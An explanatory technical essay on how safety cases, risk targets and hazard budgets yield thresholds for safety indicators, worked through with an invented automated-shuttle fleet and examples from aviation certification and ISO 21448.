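# Deriving Safety Indicator Thresholds from Safety Arguments and Risk Budgets

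## What a safety threshold is and which claim it protects

A safety threshold is a limit on some quantity measured while a system is in use, such as the number of times a self-driving vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian. When the quantity passes the limit, the operator has reason to think the system is less safe than it seemed. Aviation has long used such limits, as Denney and Pai note in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024). Developers of self-driving vehicles adopted them more recently and use them more narrowly, with each limit protecting one claim in a written argument that the vehicle is safe enough to use. To choose a limit well, developers therefore need to start from that argument.

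### The safety case

Engineers call that argument a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, while *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) begins with British rules for chemical plants in 1989. The practice has since reached carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their frameworks for advanced AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that a safety case should continue throughout a system's life, from early development to decommissioning. If nobody checks it against what happens in operation, it becomes a document that does little to keep the system safe.

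UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, brought the method to vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. Its third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving, which also require a documented safety case but prescribe no fixed performance metrics, as Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Their benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", so a manufacturer has to work out for itself how many missed pedestrians are too many.

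A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a statement about some property of the system that is either true or false. Engineers usually arrange the claims as a tree. The top claim is something like "the vehicle is acceptably safe on this route". It depends on narrower claims below it, about the sensors, the brakes or the maintenance crew. The evidence, such as test results, analyses and inspection records, is at the bottom of the tree.

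Under UL 4600, a system is safe when the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable as defined by the safety case itself (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). Risk here combines the probability of a loss with its severity. The people writing the safety case therefore have a good deal of freedom in deciding what is acceptable, and they must defend whatever top-level risk figure they choose.

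### Claims with a number in them

Many claims contain no figure. Two engineers could study the same month of driving and disagree about whether "the vehicle detects pedestrians reliably" held. If the claim instead sets a maximum number of times the vehicle may miss a pedestrian in its path per million kilometres, engineers can check it by counting. They can also combine it with other claims, for instance to work out how many injuries would follow if the brakes and the sensors both performed as claimed.

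The main advantage of a numerical claim is that it is easier to refute than a vague one, but it can also look more certain than the knowledge behind it justifies. Denney and Pai, who work with such figures at NASA, concede that there are legitimate doubts about the credibility of quantitative methods for very rare events.

In this invented example, a fleet of automated shuttles drives 1 million km a month. Its safety case contains a claim of at most one serious injury per 10 million km and, lower in the argument tree, a prediction of 4 missed detections of a pedestrian in the vehicle's path per million km.

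The fleet needs ten months to drive 10 million km, so an operator who watched only for serious injuries would wait most of a year to learn much about the claim, and people would be hurt in the meantime. Missed detections are expected about four times a month. A missed detection is a precursor, an event that can lead to harm but happens more often than the harm itself. Safeguards called barriers, such as a separate emergency braking system, usually stop a precursor from leading to an injury. Counting precursors gives the operator evidence sooner, provided that someone has worked out how the count relates to injuries.

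### What turns a measurement into a safety indicator

UL 4600 calls a measurement with this role a safety performance indicator. Denney and Pai also use the shorter "safety indicator". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) quotes a definition of the term as a metric that rests on evidence and "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim".

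A metric is a quantity computed from measurements of the system, its surroundings or its maintenance. Examples are missed detections per million km and the number of brake inspections a workshop skipped.

The requirement of evidence means that the values must come from observation, not from a calculation of how the sensors ought to perform. This is difficult because a shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian will not log the failure itself. The operator needs another source, such as a second sensor that did detect the person or staff who review the recordings afterwards. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) could count every traffic cone a detector missed because they ran the demonstration in a simulator, which, unlike a public road, provides the true position of each cone.

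Comparing the metric with a threshold then gives a yes-or-no result. Without a threshold, we cannot tell whether five missed detections per million km is too many.

Finally, whether a claim in the safety case holds must depend on the result of the comparison. This requirement separates safety indicators from the other metrics a company tracks. For example, if no claim in the safety case depends on punctuality, the share of shuttles that arrive on time is an ordinary performance metric, even if it matters a great deal to the business and has a strict target.

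Indicators are easy to confuse with evidence because test results often have thresholds too. Wagner and Carlan separate them by purpose. Evidence supports a claim, and engineers mostly gather it before an assessment. Indicators detect situations in which the claim might be false. Lagging indicators count crashes, injuries and other things that have already gone wrong, and usually belong to claims near the top of the tree. Leading indicators, such as the rate of missed detections, belong to claims further down and give earlier warning. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

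### Why the exposure belongs to the threshold

A safety threshold needs a stated exposure, which is the amount of operation over which events are counted. Exposure can be a distance, a length of time or a number of occasions. Without it, a limit such as "no more than four missed detections" is incomplete, because four would be remarkably few for a year of driving but alarming for a single morning. Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated exposure.

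The paper's example is an aircraft that taxies by itself. The safety target is a one-in-a-million probability per taxi operation that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. As an indicator, this becomes a limit of 1 overrun in 1,000,000 taxi operations. The paper expresses the same limit in flight hours by multiplying the million by the average length of a taxi operation.

They then narrow the indicator to one set of conditions: dusk, poor visibility and a wet runway. They write that if a tenth of all taxi operations take place in those conditions, the exposure becomes 100,000 operations. The permitted count is still one overrun, so the limit for those conditions is ten times looser than the general limit of one in a million. The overall target still holds if they allow no overruns in any other conditions. If they allowed one overrun per 100,000 operations in all other conditions too,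 the total could reach ten times the target.

The choice of unit matters for a similar reason. Kilometres are a suitable unit for the shuttles as long as roughly the same number of people cross their path in each kilometre. If the fleet moves from an office park to a street market, missed detections per million km will probably rise even if the sensors work as well as before. The safety case would still have a problem, since its predicted rate of 4 was for the old streets, but new sensors might not fix it.

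### What a breach implies

An indicator is in breach when its metric crosses the threshold. Ratiu and colleagues explain that, under UL 4600, a breach means the indicator's claim is false. However, a claim can also be false without a breach, because an indicator detects only some of the ways in which a claim can fail.

Suppose the shuttles detect every pedestrian but mispredict which way people will walk. The claim that the vehicles deal safely with pedestrians would then be false, even though the count of missed detections would not change. Months without a breach of the threshold therefore support the claim less strongly than a single breach counts against it.

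Ratiu and colleagues observe that a safety case for a complex vehicle is so large that engineers can attach indicators to only part of it, which leaves some claims unmonitored. An indicator that counts crashes, for example, would miss a stationary taxi blocking a fire engine. According to Koopman and Widen, emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Often the vehicle had simply stopped where it was. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, such as by raising an alarm whenever a loss occurs and no indicator lower in the tree had been in breach. This would expose the gap in monitoring, but only after the loss.

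A breach refutes the claim to which the indicator belongs, but it does not necessarily mean that somebody is about to be hurt. The claim may be deep in the tree, where working barriers may still prevent an injury and the argument may have enough slack for the top claim to hold. The responses that Ratiu and colleagues list therefore range from lowering speeds to closing areas to grounding the whole fleet, depending on how much the risk has grown. Wagner and Carlan also include grounding as a possible response while engineers find the cause and repair the system or the argument.

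Herd and Heinemann are concerned that in a purely qualitative argument, an indicator can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, so even a long record without breaches does not strengthen the claim. They instead give each claim degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. Each stretch of operation without a breach raises belief a little. A breach immediately moves some belief to disbelief, and confidence then recovers slowly.

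This is a gentler way to treat a breach, and probably closer to how engineers think, but it still needs a threshold. In their demonstration, the cone detector had found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, a little over 4 percent. In operation, a video frame counts against the claim when the detector misses at least half of the cones in it. The updating rule provides no way to relate this limit of one half to the 4 percent miss rate, and Herd and Heinemann accept that thresholds may need extensive tuning in real use.

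The UL 4600 definition has the same difficulty. A breach shows that the claim is false only if the threshold is set at the point where the claim stops being true. The operator grounds a safe fleet if the threshold is too low, whereas a threshold that is too high can let the claim be false for months without a breach.

### Where the number comes from

A threshold can come from past data, expert judgement or calculation. A baseline threshold is the average of earlier months plus an allowance for normal variation, and anything above it counts as a breach. It is good at showing that something has changed, but it has no built-in connection to how much change the safety case can tolerate. Experienced people often pick sensible limits, but when someone later asks why the limit is 8 and not 12, there may be nothing to check. A derived threshold is calculated from the claim and the amount of risk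 that the claim allows.

In practice, even a single paper may combine methods. Denney and Pai take their limit on runway overruns directly from the safety target. For one of the barriers, a backup that should disengage the aircraft's vision system when that system fails, they base the limit on the barrier's past performance. It had 8 failures in 32 flight tests, and from this they derive a limit of 2 failures in 10 operations.

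Deriving a threshold takes six steps:

1. Set the risk target, the highest rate or probability of a given harm that the developer will accept for the whole system.
2. Divide the target into risk budgets, one for each hazard, and hold back a reserve for hazards that nobody has identified yet.
3. Convert a hazard's budget into a limit value, the value of some countable metric at which the hazard uses up its budget exactly.
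4. Keep a margin between the limit value and the invalidation level, beyond which the argument no longer supports its claim, to cover what the safety case may have wrong.
5. Allow for chance in the counts, so that the operator does not mistake an unlucky month for a worse system.
6. Place a warning level before the invalidation level, early enough to leave time for a response.

The shuttle operator has not yet done any of this. Its safety case contains a claim of at most one serious injury per 10 million km and a prediction of 4 missed detections per million km. The prediction is only what the developers expect to see, so it doesn't show how much worse detection could get before the injury claim fails. A month with 5 missed detections per million km would exceed the prediction but might endanger nobody, while a month with 40 would be hard to dismiss. The operator still needs to know what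 rate should cause concern.

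## Setting the overall risk target and dividing it among hazards

The shuttle operator's risk target is its claim of at most one serious injury per 10 million km. The limit on missed detections will be derived from this target, so if the target is ten times too loose, the limit will be roughly ten times too loose, however carefully the engineers do the steps in between.

### Fixing the harm and the unit

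A target needs a defined harm and a unit of exposure before anyone can choose the number. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the American road record at about one death per 74 million miles (119 million km). One serious injury per 10 million km is about twelve times that rate, but crashes injure far more people than they kill, so the comparison does not show whether the shuttles are safer than ordinary traffic.

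Aviation regulators avoid this confusion by sorting failures into severity classes and setting a limit for each. The table gives the limits for airliners from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An entry of 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion, and all the limits are orders of magnitude, not exact values.

| Class of failure | Typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
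|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The choice of unit can also distort a target. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that people express accident rates per flight, per departure or per flight hour, and it prefers hours because time at risk relates best to people's lives. But some dangers do not grow with time. If a fault matters only during landing, averaging its probability over a ten-hour flight makes it look ten times rarer than on a one-hour flight, although each landing is equally dangerous. The FAA therefore has manufacturers calculate the probability of such a fault per flight and divide it by one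 hour, however long the flight is.

Risk targets for road vehicles are usually set per unit of distance. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that cheap automated rides may lead people to travel more, so that total deaths rise even while the rate per mile falls. Koopman would rather count deaths per head of population in the long term. That makes sense for a transport ministry, but a single operator has little control over how much a population travels, so the shuttle target stays per kilometre.

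### Choosing the number

Setting an overall risk target is easiest when a regulator has already chosen the number, as in aviation. The UN regulations for automated driving give no such number. They use a competent human driver as a comparison and also require a system to pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News (2026). Developers can therefore start from human performance or from a criterion of tolerable risk.

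The German car industry in particular has adopted the comparison with human drivers, under the name "positive risk balance". The main difficulty is choosing which drivers to compare with. Koopman and Widen imagine a new vehicle with modern safety equipment driving on empty city streets in good weather, whereas the average human driver in the statistics has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives in snow, at twilight or drunk. The type of road alone makes a large difference. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) therefore wants acceptance criteria to take account of recent accident data for the area and service in question. It gives the example of automated valet parking, for which decades-old national figures covering several kinds of vehicle would be a poor basis for comparison.

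Even with a fair baseline, someone has to decide how much safer the vehicle should be. Koopman and Widen cite a report by Kalra and Groves that supports deployment at a 10 percent improvement. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver but would broadly accept only one that was a hundred times as safe. The target for the same street could differ by a factor of about 90, depending on which source the operator follows.

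Differences in vehicle equipment can also distort the comparison. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking. The computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle, but the benefit of the braking system masks this. They call this a risk subsidy. To detect it, the operator needs a baseline of people driving vehicles with the same equipment.

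The prevailing criterion of tolerable risk in the United States and the EU is absence of unreasonable risk, while British regulators ask for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Koopman and Widen observe that regulators mostly apply both criteria to particular defects or behaviours, not to the overall rate of harm. Neither criterion therefore supplies a numerical target by itself, and they are more useful as a second test once a target exists. For example, an operator that has met its injury target should still move a shuttle stop if doing so would cheaply prevent another injury.

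### Ways to divide the target

The engineers responsible for the doors need their own risk budget, because a target for the whole system does not specify how safe the doors must be.

The simplest method is to give every hazard an equal share of the risk budget. This requires only a count of the hazards, which helps early in a project when data is scarce, and it favours no team. But equal shares ignore how the hazards differ. If a shuttle's door hazards and pedestrian collisions received the same budget, the door budget would probably be far larger than needed, while the collision budget might be impossible to meet.

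Developers can instead divide the target in proportion to the harm they expect from each hazard. If pedestrian collisions cause half of all serious injuries on comparable services, they get half the target. Every team then has to reduce its risk by the same proportion, which seems fair and is usually feasible. The weakness is that the allowances copy the current pattern of accidents. A hazard may be large only because nobody has tried to reduce it, and the data may come from vehicles with human drivers, who make different mistakes.

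A third method sets the shares by what is achievable or cheapest. Engineers tighten the risk budgets where improving safety is cheap and relax them where further improvement would be very expensive. This minimizes total harm for a fixed amount of money, but it leaves more of the risk with the people exposed to the expensive hazards.

Whichever method the developer chooses, part of the target can go into the reserve for unidentified hazards. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company, lists hazards for an automated vehicle that include collisions, hard braking, moving doors, electric shock and fire, but also a medical emergency or an assault on board. The last two are easy to overlook because the driver would deal with them on an ordinary bus. A developer who had allocated the whole target and then discovered them would have to cut the budgets for other hazards or quietly raise the target.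 There is no good formula for the size of the reserve, and a large reserve makes every other budget stricter. The reserve has a different purpose from a margin, which covers errors in the estimates for known hazards.

### How airliners came to have a limit of one in a billion

The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure combines two of these methods. The FAA traces it to the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of such accidents. Systems therefore received a proportional share:

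10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

For Concorde this was a limit on all catastrophic system failures together. Checking it meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the authority found impractical. In its later general requirements it assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

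The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) repeats the calculation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and admits that the figure of one hundred was chosen "arbitrarily". Its reason is that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets a total of 10⁻⁷ until they have analysed all its systems together, whereas a team working on one system can check its own design against 10⁻⁹.

For decades, American guidance left out this reasoning. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the predecessor of the current circular, gives the 10⁻⁹ limit and mentions historical accident data, but not the 10 percent figure or the assumption of a hundred conditions. The older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309*, did include the derivation. An engineer who knew only the 10⁻⁹ limit would have no reason to count an aircraft's catastrophic failure conditions. If there were 300, each exactly at the limit, the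 total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the original target.

The arithmetic is loose in another way, because the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. A hundred conditions at 3 × 10⁻⁹ each would also bring the total to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The FAA seems untroubled by this, with some justification. It states that the values are not goals for the accident rate and that it has kept them because the aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. It also never relies on the number alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Decades of service now justify the limit more than the original calculation does. A shuttle operator could copy the method, but it has no such service record to support the result.

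An average over all flights can also hide a few dangerous ones. If a backup fails unnoticed, the aircraft flies with less protection until the next inspection. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault arises four times per million hours and goes unchecked for 1,000 hours, which gives a 0.4 percent chance that it is present. The fault would be catastrophic in combination with a second failure. The combined probability is 10⁻⁹, right at the limit, but the design does not pass because the FAA allows at most a 0.1 percent chance that the hidden fault is present. The FAA also requires that, with that fault present, the remaining failures not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. These extra limits protect passengers on the flights where the hidden fault is present.

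### A risk norm for automated driving

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar budget to automated vehicles. Carmakers normally start by listing hazards and the driving situations in which each could hurt somebody, under the ISO 26262 standard. Warg and colleagues start from the outcomes instead, because they argue that the list of situations is practically endless for a vehicle that drives itself. The list also depends on the vehicle's own decisions, since a shuttle that slows down early will have to brake hard less often.

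Their risk norm has several consequence classes, each with a maximum frequency. In their example three classes cover injuries and deaths, and three cover lesser events such as damaged bodywork or other road users having to make emergency manoeuvres. The developer then sorts all possible incidents into incident types. For pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the paper distinguishes:

- passing within one metre at more than 10 km/h without a collision
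- colliding at less than 10 km/h
- colliding at between 10 and 70 km/h.

One incident type can contribute to several consequence classes. The norm holds if, in every class, the contributions of all the types add up to less than that class's limit. For a class v and n incident types, the condition is

f(v,1) + f(v,2) + … + f(v,n) < F(v),

where f(v,k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k lead to consequence v, and F(v) is the acceptable frequency of that consequence.

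Warg and colleagues suppose that 70 percent of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30 percent cause moderate ones. The table below applies that split to invented collision frequencies per billion km. The split for fast collisions is also invented, and each collision harms one person.

| | Collisions | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow collisions | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0 |
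| Fast collisions | 100 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Total | 1,100 | 720 | 370 | 10 |
| Limit | | 1,000 | 350 | 15 |

This vehicle does not meet the norm because it causes 20 too many moderate injuries, which the unused allowance for light injuries cannot offset. The developer could reduce slow collisions to 900, which would bring moderate injuries down to 340. Reducing fast collisions to 70 would bring them down to 349 and also prevent three deaths. Either change would satisfy the inequality, so the developer can choose the one that is easier to build.

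Each incident type then becomes a safety goal, such as keeping slow collisions with vulnerable road users below 900 per billion km, so engineers must be able to work with the types. Separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h would probably be too fine a distinction, but a boundary at 10 km/h may be useful if severe injuries become much more likely above it. Warg and colleagues also note that pedestrians with haemophilia would suffer worse injuries, but that a separate type for them would be pointless because the vehicle's sensors cannot recognise them.

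The scheme has no reserve. Warg and colleagues rely on a classification that is complete by definition, in which every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one type. This is an advantage over a list of hazards, which can always be missing something. However, the developer may still not know every cause of an incident. A collision caused by an unforeseen fault belongs to an existing category, but the developer will have left that fault out when estimating how often such collisions happen. A reserve would still be useful to cover such faults.

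Warg and colleagues expect objections to a document that in effect permits a company to kill and injure a certain number of people. They reply that existing standards also allow such harm, but less openly, which can hide weaknesses in the argument. They leave the acceptable frequencies to be determined by society, customers and the state of the art.

### Where an allocation goes wrong

Hazard budgets can add up to the overall risk target and still permit more harm than the target, often because hazards share causes. Adding the hazards' expected rates is still correct in that case, because averages add whether or not the events are related. The error comes from multiplying probabilities as if the events were independent to show that a hazard is within its budget.

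If two sensors on a shuttle each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if low sun blinds both sensors once in 10,000 encounters, they will fail together about a hundred times as often. The same glare may also cause collisions with cyclists and parked cars, so several hazards could exceed their budgets in the same week.

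The FAA asks manufacturers to check whether failures assumed to be independent could share a cause, such as fire, lightning, maintenance errors or equipment installed too close together. In its worked example, one failure's rate, taken alone, is exactly the permitted 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the failure does not pass because another one combines with the same hidden fault and the FAA adds the two together. Software is an additional common cause in automated fleets. Koopman and Widen warn that one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it.

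Categories can overlap. If a shuttle brakes hard for a pedestrian and a passenger falls, the pedestrian team and the passenger team might both count the injury, which wastes some of the budget. Worse, each team might leave it to the other, so that neither counts it. Warg and colleagues' rule that every incident has exactly one type prevents both errors in principle, but they concede that some incidents are hard to define, such as a crash between two other vehicles that the automated one provoked.

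Budgets also have to be converted to the same unit before they are added up. A door supplier might promise at most one serious injury per 10 million door closings, which sounds like the shuttle's target of one per 10 million km. If the shuttle stops twice per kilometre and closes its doors once at each stop, the supplier's figure amounts to 2 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per km, so the doors alone would be allowed twice the target for the entire vehicle.

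### Totals that hide who bears the risk

An allocation can avoid all these errors and still be unfair to some people. Warg and colleagues suggest that collisions with children might be harder to avoid than collisions with adults. A developer who allocated the target according to cost might then assign all the permitted deaths to children. Total deaths could be well below those caused by human drivers, and every inequality in the norm would hold, but they think the result would hardly be acceptable. Their formula does not prevent this because it limits the total for each consequence class, not the share of any one group.

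Koopman and Widen use similar examples to make a broader argument. In one, automated vehicles halve the number of road deaths, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. They conclude that lower net risk, the total harm after offsetting gains and losses, is necessary but not sufficient, and that a developer should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups and keep negligent driving extremely rare. They point out that the law does not excuse a negligent killing because the same driver has saved many other people.

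They also raise the practical objection that deaths per mile are too rare for a young fleet to show whether it has reduced them. In 2026, Koopman still found no company with enough data to draw a statistically credible conclusion about its death rate.

Koopman's later essay gives a more extreme version of the thought experiment, in which American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. All the victims are now children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding vehicles that ran red lights. Koopman rejects giving children's deaths a greater weight in one overall score, because good performance elsewhere could still outweigh them. The essay instead proposes a minimum standard for each concern, and a vehicle that misses any of them is unacceptable.

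The obvious reply is that the vehicles in this example save 30,000 lives a year. Kalra and Groves similarly argue that more people will die if we wait for nearly perfect vehicles. Those people are hard to identify, so they attract less sympathy than a child on a crossing, but their deaths are just as real. Koopman partly agrees, writing that acceptance may start with vehicles that save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other standards. Much of his essay also concerns what the public will tolerate, but predicting public opinion does not settle which outcome is better.

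If there are enough groups, a rule against increasing any group's risk would block almost any change, because at least one group would probably fare worse. The rule would also treat the present distribution of road deaths as fair.

These replies are strong arguments against holding back a system that is already saving many lives, but they are weaker while a developer is still dividing up its risk target. At that stage nobody has to choose between 30,000 adults and 10,000 children, because the engineers can still put more work into detecting children. Separate limits for a few groups, made up of people who do not benefit from the vehicles or cannot protect themselves, would prevent the worst outcomes with modest drawbacks. The developer should choose those groups beforehand, since anyone who searches the accident data afterwards can find a group that did badly.

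### The shuttle fleet's budgets

The shuttle operator counts serious injuries to anyone, inside or outside the vehicle, and measures exposure in kilometres. Its target is one serious injury per 10 million km, or 10⁻⁷ per km. It divides the target as follows, again with invented figures.

| Part of the target | Share | Serious injuries per km | Equivalent to one injury in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian collisions | 40% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 million km |
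| All other known hazards | 40% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 million km |
| Reserve | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 million km |

The operator gives pedestrian collisions a large budget of their own because it expects them to cause about as much harm as all other known hazards together. The separate budget also limits the risk to pedestrians as a group, so the operator cannot offset extra pedestrian injuries with a smoother ride for passengers. It does not specifically protect children, who would need their own limit within it.

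A passenger's fall when the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian counts under the other known hazards, since the shuttle has not hit anyone. The operator keeps the reserve for newly identified hazards, such as a wheelchair ramp that can trap a foot. When someone identifies one, the operator moves part of the reserve to it and records why. The operator does not use the reserve when a known hazard exceeds its budget, because nothing would then be left for new hazards.

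Together, the known hazards may therefore cause at most one serious injury per 12.5 million km, which is stricter than the overall target. Pedestrian collisions alone may cause at most one per 25 million km. At 1 million km a month, the fleet needs more than two years to drive that far, so the operator has to work out how many missed detections the budget allows.

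## Turning a hazard's share into a limit on something measurable

The shuttle operator's risk budget for pedestrian collisions is 4 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per km, but its engineers count missed detections. To connect the two, they need the probability that a missed detection ends in a serious injury. In the invented example, the emergency stop that should catch a missed pedestrian fails 1 time in 100, and 1 collision in 5 injures somebody seriously. The probability is therefore

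0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002,

or one serious injury for every 500 missed detections. Dividing the budget by this probability gives the limit value:

4 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ missed detections per km,

which is 20 per million km.

The predicted rate in the safety case is 4 missed detections per million km, which would use a fifth of the budget. A month with 5 would therefore not threaten the injury claim. But if the rate stayed at 40, the shuttles would cause about one serious pedestrian injury per 12.5 million km, twice the rate the budget allows.

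### Solving for the limit

The method works for other hazards too. Engineers write the hazard's risk R as a function of a metric m, set it equal to the risk budget B, and solve for m. In the simplest case, every counted event has the same probability p of ending in the harm. Then R(m) = m × p, and the limit value is B ÷ p.

Metrics further from the harm usually give more events to count but require more assumptions. If the engineers counted pedestrian collisions instead of missed detections, they would need to estimate only the 1-in-5 injury figure, and the limit would be 0.2 collisions per million km. At 1 million km a month, that is one collision in five months. The limit on missed detections is 20 a month, but calculating it also requires an estimate of how often the emergency stop fails.

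Sometimes the equation has no useful solution. If the shuttles would exceed the budget even with no missed detections, perhaps because their brakes are poor, no limit on missed detections can keep them within it. The operator has to improve the brakes or change the allocation. Other metrics need both an upper and a lower limit. Very frequent emergency stops suggest that detection has become worse, while a sudden absence of them may mean that the emergency stop has stopped working.

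### The conversion in ISO 21448

The car industry has a published formula for this step. ISO 21448, released in June 2022, is a standard for the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with harm that a vehicle causes although nothing in it is broken, for example because its camera cannot recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examine an example in one of its annexes, which breaks an accepted rate of harm into four factors:

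A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

The vertical bar means "given", and the terms are:

- A_H, the accepted rate of the harm
- R_HB, the rate of the hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason
- P(E|HB), the probability that the behaviour happens in circumstances where it can do harm
- P(C|E), the probability that nobody can then control the situation
- P(S|C), the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count.

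Solving for the hazardous behaviour gives the rate that the developer can tolerate:

R_HB = A_H ÷ [P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)].

The shuttle calculation is an example of this formula. The operator counts only missed pedestrians who are in the vehicle's path, so P(E|HB) is 1. The 0.01 for control is the chance that the emergency stop fails, and the 0.2 for severity comes from the injury figure.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) applies the formula to automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The standard's basic example requires unintended braking to be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by people, which in effect treats every unintended braking as a collision. The formula removes this exaggeration. Suppose a carmaker accepts one injury per 100 million km from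 unintended braking. If another car is close behind in 1 case in 10, its driver fails to stop in 1 in 10 of those cases, and 1 in 10 of the collisions injures somebody, the car may brake for no reason at most once per 100,000 km.

Under the standard, developers use the result to decide how far test vehicles must drive before release. For the shuttles, testing against the limit on missed detections would take 1/500 as much driving as testing against the injury budget. The same limit is useful after release. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard requires developers to monitor then whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

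Putze and colleagues find three faults in the formula. One is that it makes each probability depend only on the previous step, when it should depend on everything that has already happened. The shuttle operator's 1 in 5 has to apply to collisions that follow both a missed detection and a failed emergency stop. The shuttle has probably not slowed down at all in those collisions, so the average for all pedestrian collisions would be too low. If the true figure were 2 in 5, the limit would be 10 instead of 20.

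The formula also leaves out other ways of causing the same harm. In an example by Putze and colleagues, sheets of ice slide off a truck and injure people in the automated vehicle behind. This can happen because the vehicle followed too closely or swerved badly, and the two contributions must be added. The shuttle calculation also omits other causes, since it assumes that every pedestrian collision begins with a missed detection. If the shuttles also hit people they had detected but whose movements they mispredicted, and these collisions used a quarter of the budget, the limit on missed detections would fall to 15.

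The standard's example treats the three probabilities as known from field data, although they can depend on the vehicle. A vehicle that tends to take motorways will spend more time behind trucks. A software update that made the shuttles drive faster would probably raise the share of collisions with serious injuries and so lower the limit, even if the sensors had not changed.

Putze and colleagues propose summing over every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event, with each probability conditional on all the earlier steps. If the list is complete, the sum cannot understate the risk, though it can overstate it when combinations overlap. This method requires estimating many more probabilities. They also note that the standard does not require developers to quantify risk. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise complain in *Decomposition and Quantification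 of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard offers little quantitative guidance.

A limit per kilometre can also be converted into a limit per encounter. Betschinske and colleagues write the rate of a hazardous behaviour as the frequency of its trigger multiplied by the probability of the behaviour once the trigger is present. If pedestrians step into a shuttle's path 10,000 times per million km, a limit of 20 missed detections over that distance allows 1 miss in 500 encounters. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes acceptance criteria of this form, which cap the probability of hazardous behaviour in a given set of situations. A limit per encounter helps when a fleet moves from an office park to a street market. If encounters become four times as frequent, the shuttles may miss only 1 pedestrian in 2,000, and the operator can check before the move whether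 the sensors meet that limit.

### Several causes and several barriers

Many hazards have more than one cause and more than one barrier. Engineers often draw them as a bow-tie diagram, with the causes on the left, one dangerous event in the middle and the harm on the right. The barriers are on the paths between them.

Denney and Pai draw such a diagram for their self-taxiing aircraft, which uses a camera to follow the runway centreline. The aircraft may stray from the line because its controller malfunctions or because something obscures the markings. Barriers such as monitoring software and a backup controller are meant to keep it on the line. If they fail, emergency braking should stop the aircraft before it runs off the side of the runway.

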